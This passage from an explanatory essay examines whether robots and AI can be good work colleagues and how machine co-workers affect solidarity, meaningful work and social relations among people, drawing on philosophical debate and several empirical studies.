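Nyholm came to accept much of this objection before Bieber and Unruh published it. In a 2023 chapter that asks again whether a robot can be a good colleague, he argues that robots cannot show solidarity. According to Bieber and Unruh, his reason is that solidarity requires an understanding of another person's situation and certain emotional capacities. He also doubts that robots can give recognition, since properly recognising a fellow baker, for example, requires a sense of what it takes to be a baker who deserves it. Robots could still behave like good colleagues on this view, but the value of that behaviour would be limited.

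In *AI, Robot Co-workers and Humans* (2024), Nyholm takes a milder position. Bieber and Unruh report that he allows robots to be good colleagues to some degree, though perhaps "only a very limited degree". Nyholm had presented the material for the 2024 chapter in August 2021, so he may not have formed the views in the two chapters in the order he published them. The chapters therefore don't necessarily show a retreat followed by a partial recovery.

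The idea of degrees comes from the philosopher Helen Ryland, who argues in *It’s Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* (2021) that most of the supposed requirements for friendship are optional. In her view, only mutual good will is necessary, and a friendship is stronger the more of the other components it has. Her work friend Bill shares activities with her. Her pen pal May offers empathy and a sense of equality, which makes that friendship stronger, and her old friend Sam offers more still. Ryland considers all three real friends and concludes that people can already have a weak but real friendship with some social robots.

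Ryland defends the good will of robots mainly by saying that the idea of murderous robots comes from fiction and that designers program social robots not to harm people. But not wishing someone harm is different from wishing them well, and a robot without an inner life presumably wishes people neither good nor harm. If even a weak friendship requires good will, such a robot is not a friend.

Nyholm can borrow the idea of degrees without this problem, provided that the threshold for colleagues is lower. The example of the indifferent nurse suggests that it is, since she is a good colleague despite having little good will towards anyone. Reliable help and decent treatment might be enough to meet the threshold, with solidarity and recognition making someone a better colleague still. A robot could then be a good colleague to a limited degree, as Nyholm says.

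Bieber and Unruh accept that this is compatible with their argument. But they insist that a machine without feelings or interests can only be so good a colleague, however much its behaviour improves. Human colleagues vary because of their abilities, resources and motivation, and an unhelpful one may improve. Nyholm's 2023 doubts about solidarity and recognition seem to commit him to a limit on machines as well.

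The remaining disagreement is largely about how to use the word "good". People who judge a colleague by conduct will call a robot that meets most of the criteria a good colleague, while people who judge by the relationship will call it useful but less than a good colleague. The choice matters most to a worker whose only colleagues are robots. If she works with five people and a robot, she can get recognition from the people and heavy lifting from the robot. If she works with five robots, she has no one at work to provide what a robot can't.

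### Were the soldiers mistaken?

Soldiers reportedly honoured Boomer, a destroyed robot, and some of what they did is easier to defend than the rest. They could miss the machine and gather to mark its loss without believing it had an inner life. In his essay for IEET, Danaher suggests that the soldiers had a bond of use or pleasure with Boomer, which can be valuable even if it is one-sided. *Are friends electric?*, a review of research on relationships with robots, describes a similar ceremony at a Buddhist temple in Japan in 2015 for robot dogs that were about to be dismantled. A funeral also gives the mourners a real shared experience, whether or not the robot had an inner life.

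The claim that robots can be good colleagues supports the soldiers less than one might expect, because a remote-controlled robot meets so few of the criteria. But the robot did go to the bomb in a person's place, and the soldiers had good reason to be glad of that and to say so.

The medals are harder to justify. The meaning of a Purple Heart depends on the recipient having had something to lose. The robot had nothing to lose, for the same reason that a machine cannot show full solidarity. A soldier who awarded the medal in earnest therefore gave the robot the wrong kind of honour, even if he knew that it felt nothing. If he meant the award as a joke or as theatre, he made no such mistake, though the people who were reportedly upset about it may have had a point, since real Purple Hearts go to people who were wounded.

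A colonel stopped the test of a crippled robot because he called it "inhumane". If he meant this literally, he thought the machine could suffer, and an argument that sets inner life aside cannot support him. Smids warns that giving robots too much moral status is harmful and could even lead someone to risk their life for a machine they wrongly believe is worth it. For example, a soldier who walked towards a bomb to save the robot would be taking the risk it was meant to spare him.

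## What machine co-workers do to relations among people at work

A machine at work can change how people treat each other, so even one that behaves like a good colleague can make a workplace worse.

### Five aspects of meaningful work

*Robots in the Workplace* (Smids, Nyholm and Berkers, 2020), the companion paper to Nyholm and Smids' article, distinguishes five aspects of meaningful work: pursuing a purpose, social relationships, exercising skills and developing oneself, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. Smids and colleagues conclude that robots can make work significantly more or less meaningful. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) goes through the same five aspects, with warehouses as the main example.

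Robots could improve or worsen four of the five aspects of work: purpose, skills, recognition and autonomy. A robot that takes over dull, dirty or dangerous tasks can leave people with work that has a clearer purpose. People may learn new skills if they move on to coordinating or repairing robots, but lose old ones if they only watch a machine do their former tasks. Mastering difficult equipment can earn a worker recognition, but Hosseini and colleagues warn of "achievement gaps", where machines do so much that people have little left to take credit for. Workers gain autonomy if they can reshape their jobs around the robot, but lose it if they cannot switch the robot off. The effects can also differ between workers in the same warehouse. A headset that tells pickers which shelf to visit next leaves them little to decide, but may help their team leader coach them.

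Hosseini and colleagues find it less clear that new technology can improve social relationships than other aspects of work. They suggest that most employers should simply try to keep it from damaging relations within the team. They mention the debate about robot colleagues but do not rely on robots to make up for lost human contact, which is notable because Nyholm is a co-author.

If social relationships are only one aspect among five, gains in the other four could outweigh a loss in relationships. Ugar considers relationships the most important of the five, especially in sub-Saharan Africa. In the ethical tradition Ugar describes, someone becomes a person in the full moral sense partly by building relationships with others. For a worker who holds this view, more interesting tasks will not easily make up for isolation.

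### What society gets from colleagues

Besides the six goods that colleagues can give each other, Bieber and Unruh describe two that benefit society. The first is empowerment. At work, people practise explaining themselves, compromising and getting things done together, which are skills they also need as citizens of a democracy. The second is social cohesion, which grows when people of different backgrounds and political views get used to each other by working together. Here Bieber and Unruh draw on the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, who considers the workplace central to holding a modern democracy together.

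Friends can teach some of this too, but people are biased in their favour, so Bieber and Unruh think dealing with colleagues is better practice for dealing with the public. For example, a bus driver who manages to agree on a holiday rota with someone he dislikes learns something his friends would probably never have taught him.

Bieber and Unruh imagine advanced artificial colleagues that can detect people's moods, play different roles and teach negotiation or anger management. They doubt that even these machines could fully provide the two social goods. Talking to such a machine would be training for relationships among equals, whereas working with a person is already such a relationship. The machine would also be acting as a teacher, which it could do just as well in a classroom.

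These reasons are more convincing for cohesion than for empowerment. If a shy employee learns to speak up in meetings, it hardly matters that she learned it from a machine. But cohesion requires people to get to know each other, and an employee who has spent a year working with a machine may not have got to know anyone.

Bieber and Unruh expect management to control a firm's AI systems centrally, because the systems are expensive to develop but cost almost nothing to copy. They agree with Evans, Robbins and Bryson that this would shift power towards the owners of capital.

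### The informer and the perfect colleague

Bieber and Unruh use two extreme scenarios to show how artificial colleagues could harm relations among people. In one, managers use the machines to monitor workers continuously and learn from how they interact. Workers might then stop taking breaks to chat, or stop complaining together about conditions, for fear of the consequences. A machine could monitor people this way and still meet most of the criteria for a good colleague, such as being punctual, polite and helpful. People would also tell it more if it were better at conversation.

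Parts of this scenario already exist. Hosseini and colleagues describe warehouse tools that record how long a picker takes to reach a shelf, scan a product and put it in a bin. These tools are not presented as colleagues, so workers at least have less reason to confide in them.

In the other scenario, the workers control the machines collectively, and the machines exist only to be as virtuous as one could wish a colleague to be. Bieber and Unruh think that people might seem impulsive, emotional and bothersome by comparison, and that workers might withdraw from each other. This is more speculative, since people already work alongside unusually patient colleagues without giving up on everyone else. But a machine, unlike a patient person, has no bad days and no limit on its hours, so it can be everybody's first choice every time.

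### The priority principle

Bieber and Unruh conclude that policy should follow a Principle of Strict Priority of Human Collegial Relationships. Under this principle, policymakers assessing how a proposal would affect collegial relationships should give strict priority to people's opportunities to have valuable collegial relationships with other people. The principle applies to governments that regulate workplaces and to industry leaders who set rules for their own sector, but it does not place a moral or legal duty on individual managers.

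Bieber and Unruh give the example of deciding whether to permit or encourage humanoid robots that can sense and speak in warehouses. Suppose that pickers talk to each other for 60 minutes in a shift, and that the robots would cut this to 40 minutes but add three hours of pleasant conversation with a machine. If minutes are a fair measure of opportunity, the three hours cannot make up for the lost 20 minutes, and neither could six hours. The robots would make the warehouse worse for collegial relationships.

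The warehouse might still be right to bring in the robots. They might prevent back injuries, and the principle does not settle whether that is worth losing 20 minutes of conversation, or how free employers should be to run their workplaces. The principle could even support using robots, because human relationships might improve if robots took over the noisiest work and the pickers could hear each other.

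Bieber and Unruh's argument seems too weak to support strict priority. They accept that machines can provide some collegial goods in part, so a large enough gain from machines should outweigh a tiny loss among people. A night porter might gladly give up two minutes of chat at handover for a machine that kept him company until morning. Bieber and Unruh could reply that two minutes hardly affect his opportunity to have human colleagues, which is what the principle protects. This is reasonable, but then someone has to decide how large a loss must be before it counts.

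Bieber and Unruh (2025), in *Debating the Priority of Human Collegial Relationships*, respond to a different objection, from Nicholas Carroll, who argues that the principle gives too little guidance on how to act to be a plausible governance principle, and proposes an amended version. The warehouse example supports his objection somewhat, because a policymaker who has applied the principle still has most of the decision to make. Bieber and Unruh had already conceded in their original article that the principle covers how to weigh certain considerations, not what to do.

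The principle can still be useful, even if it rules out only one bad argument. A firm that wanted to replace most of a team could not defend the plan by promising the remaining staff excellent robot colleagues. It would have to show that lower costs or fewer injuries were worth the loss of human colleagues.

### Solidarity among workers

Juri Viehoff describes a similar loss in *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog. In his example, an engineer's company gradually replaces her co-workers with AI agents as they retire or move to other posts. She keeps her role, and may still have good pay and a secure job. She can also still enjoy her work, get better at it and respect herself for it, because Viehoff thinks that none of these essentially depends on co-workers. But she loses solidarity, in two forms.

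Productive solidarity arises when people make something together that they all value, and each sees the others' contributions as essential. Viehoff's examples are a newsroom and a surgical team. He argues that AI agents erode this solidarity because they cannot appreciate an engineer's work or share in her success. His argument is close to Bieber and Unruh's about recognition, and like theirs it depends on machines' lack of an inner life.

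Labour solidarity arises among people who have to sell their labour and share an interest in resisting bad treatment. It takes the form of unions, strikes and collective bargaining. An AI agent does not help with these, since it belongs to the employer. Replacing people with agents also removes the corridor chat in which workers discover shared grievances, and employers can use similar software to rank the remaining workers against each other.

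The argument about labour solidarity is harder for Nyholm and Smids to answer, because it is largely about behaviour. Being consistently at work counts in a robot's favour on their list of criteria, but it is what strikers least want from a colleague during a strike. A company could program its robots to stop when the staff walked out, but it has a strong incentive not to.

Viehoff claims only that replacing colleagues makes collective action harder, not impossible. Screenwriters often work apart from each other and still go on strike. The engineer could join a union with people at other firms, but she would have to seek out allies instead of meeting them at the coffee machine.

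### Imagined robot teammates

The early evidence comes from experiments in which people imagined working with robots. Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues (2020), in *Sharing a work team with robots*, asked 1,003 Americans in January 2019 to picture a new job in a team of five. The other four members were all people, three people and a robot, or all robots. Participants rated statements such as "I am glad to be a member of this team" on a scale from 1 to 7. Their identification with the team averaged 4.88 with no robots, 4.67 with one and 3.85 with four.

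In April 2019, Savela and colleagues repeated the experiment with 969 new participants, but replaced the one-robot team with a team of three robots and one other person. Identification with the team averaged 4.58 for the human team, 3.99 with three robots and 3.83 with four, though the difference between three and four robots was not statistically significant. One robot in a mostly human team therefore seems to have little effect on identification, while being outnumbered by robots lowers it considerably more.

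Part of this drop is unsurprising. In the first experiment, people felt much less similar to a team of four robots than to a human team (3.30 against 4.76), which may only reflect the fact that robots differ from people. But they also felt less attached to the robot team and valued their membership less (4.07 against 4.92). People with a positive attitude towards robots identified more with the teams that included them.

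In *Emotional reactions to robot colleagues in a role-playing experiment* (Savela, Oksanen and colleagues, 2021), participants wrote a short social media post about an imagined first day at work. Several computer programs scored the posts' emotional tone. On one scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the 1,003 participants averaged 0.59 with human teammates, 0.43 with one robot and 0.29 with four. A second sample of 969 people also wrote less positively about teams with robots. So did a third sample of 1,059 in April 2020, even when the robots were only co-workers at the same workplace. The average post about robots was still positive. Savela and colleagues attribute the less positive tone to the oddness of the situation and the lack of social contact.

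The first two samples match those in the 2020 paper in size, date and average age, so they are probably the same people, and the two papers are not independent evidence. Neither paper measured behaviour at work. The participants never met a robot, and each had to decide what kind of robot to imagine. A feeling of oddness might also wear off after a few weeks in the job.

### Real robots at three Swedish workplaces

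In *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work*, Regin Öborn, Palm and colleagues interviewed 21 employees and managers at workplaces that already had robots: a mechanical workshop, a university laboratory and restaurants in an amusement park. What people say about their work may differ from what they do, and the researchers had looked for places where robots were regarded as colleagues, but the interviewees knew the machines they were talking about.

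At the laboratory, two robots took over some of the physically straining work, such as opening and sorting samples. Their arrival got people from different departments talking, and staff gathered to watch the unpacking. One employee said that the time saved let people "breathe and talk". But the number of samples kept growing and staff now had to look after the robots, so the extra time largely disappeared. At all three workplaces, the early excitement faded as the robots became routine.

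In the restaurants, robots carried food from the kitchen and dirty dishes back. A manager thought this had brought the work of different employees closer together. But one employee had less reason to go into the kitchen and talk to the people there because a robot fetched the food, and described standing alone in the café for almost ten hours a day. Staff also had to rescue robots that got stuck when the restaurant was full. Hosseini and colleagues had warned that people could be burdened with part of a robot's job on top of their own.

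Management wanted the restaurant robots to take over the tiring job of carrying plates, and they did, but the waiting staff had met the cooks on those trips to the kitchen. The robots therefore did not have to be bad colleagues to cause this isolation, and a better robot would have made the trips even less necessary. A manager who noticed the problem could give people another reason to meet, but would first have to realise that carrying plates had a social purpose.

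Other employees found the robots good company. At the laboratory, someone who often worked alone in the room where staff sent off samples liked having a robot "chugging on over there". Workers at the mechanical workshop talked to their robot and sometimes patted it when it had behaved well, though it looked the least human of the machines in the study. The interviews suggest that robots may ease loneliness where people already work alone and cause it where they replace contact between people, but they covered only 21 people at three workplaces, too few to establish this pattern.

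The workplaces also differed in how much say employees had. Some laboratory staff helped decide what the robots would do, while restaurant staff felt uninformed. Hosseini and colleagues recommend treating new workplace technology as a social experiment, with workers told about the risks, able to influence the experiment and free to withdraw. The laboratory came closer to this. Its manager let staff choose whether to use the robots, but would tell anyone who complained about the workload to use them.

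### Asking a colleague or asking the software

Software can similarly reduce contact between colleagues by removing the need to ask each other for help. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, gave 248 knowledge workers descriptions of tasks done with or without generative AI. Participants rated how willing they would be to seek a colleague's help afterwards and how connected they would feel to that colleague. Across 2,444 ratings, both were lower when the task had involved AI. AI reduced willingness to seek help most for brainstorming, and it weakened relationships more for ordinary staff than for managers.

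These ratings measure intentions in imagined situations, so they do not show that people who use AI ask their colleagues for less help. They also concern language models, not robots. But Chow and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Someone who asks a colleague for help may look incompetent and will owe a favour, while a chatbot is always available and using it creates no obligation. This resembles a mild version of Bieber and Unruh's perfect colleague. People could turn to the machine because asking it is slightly easier, even if they do not find their colleagues tiresome.

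Asking for less help can also benefit colleagues, because every question interrupts somebody. Someone who has repeatedly explained the expenses form may be grateful not to explain it again. Chow and colleagues also cite research that linked frequent use of AI at work to loneliness, but found that this use increased people's need for company and led them to help their colleagues more.

Participants were also more willing to seek help from colleagues when they imagined using AI in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see it, than when they imagined using it privately. A company could make that change cheaply. But Chow and colleagues warn against making all AI use visible, citing studies in which people judged co-workers who used AI to be lazier or less competent. Managers can often see a shared workspace too, so a company that introduced one to keep colleagues talking might also give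 managers a record of questions their staff could not answer.
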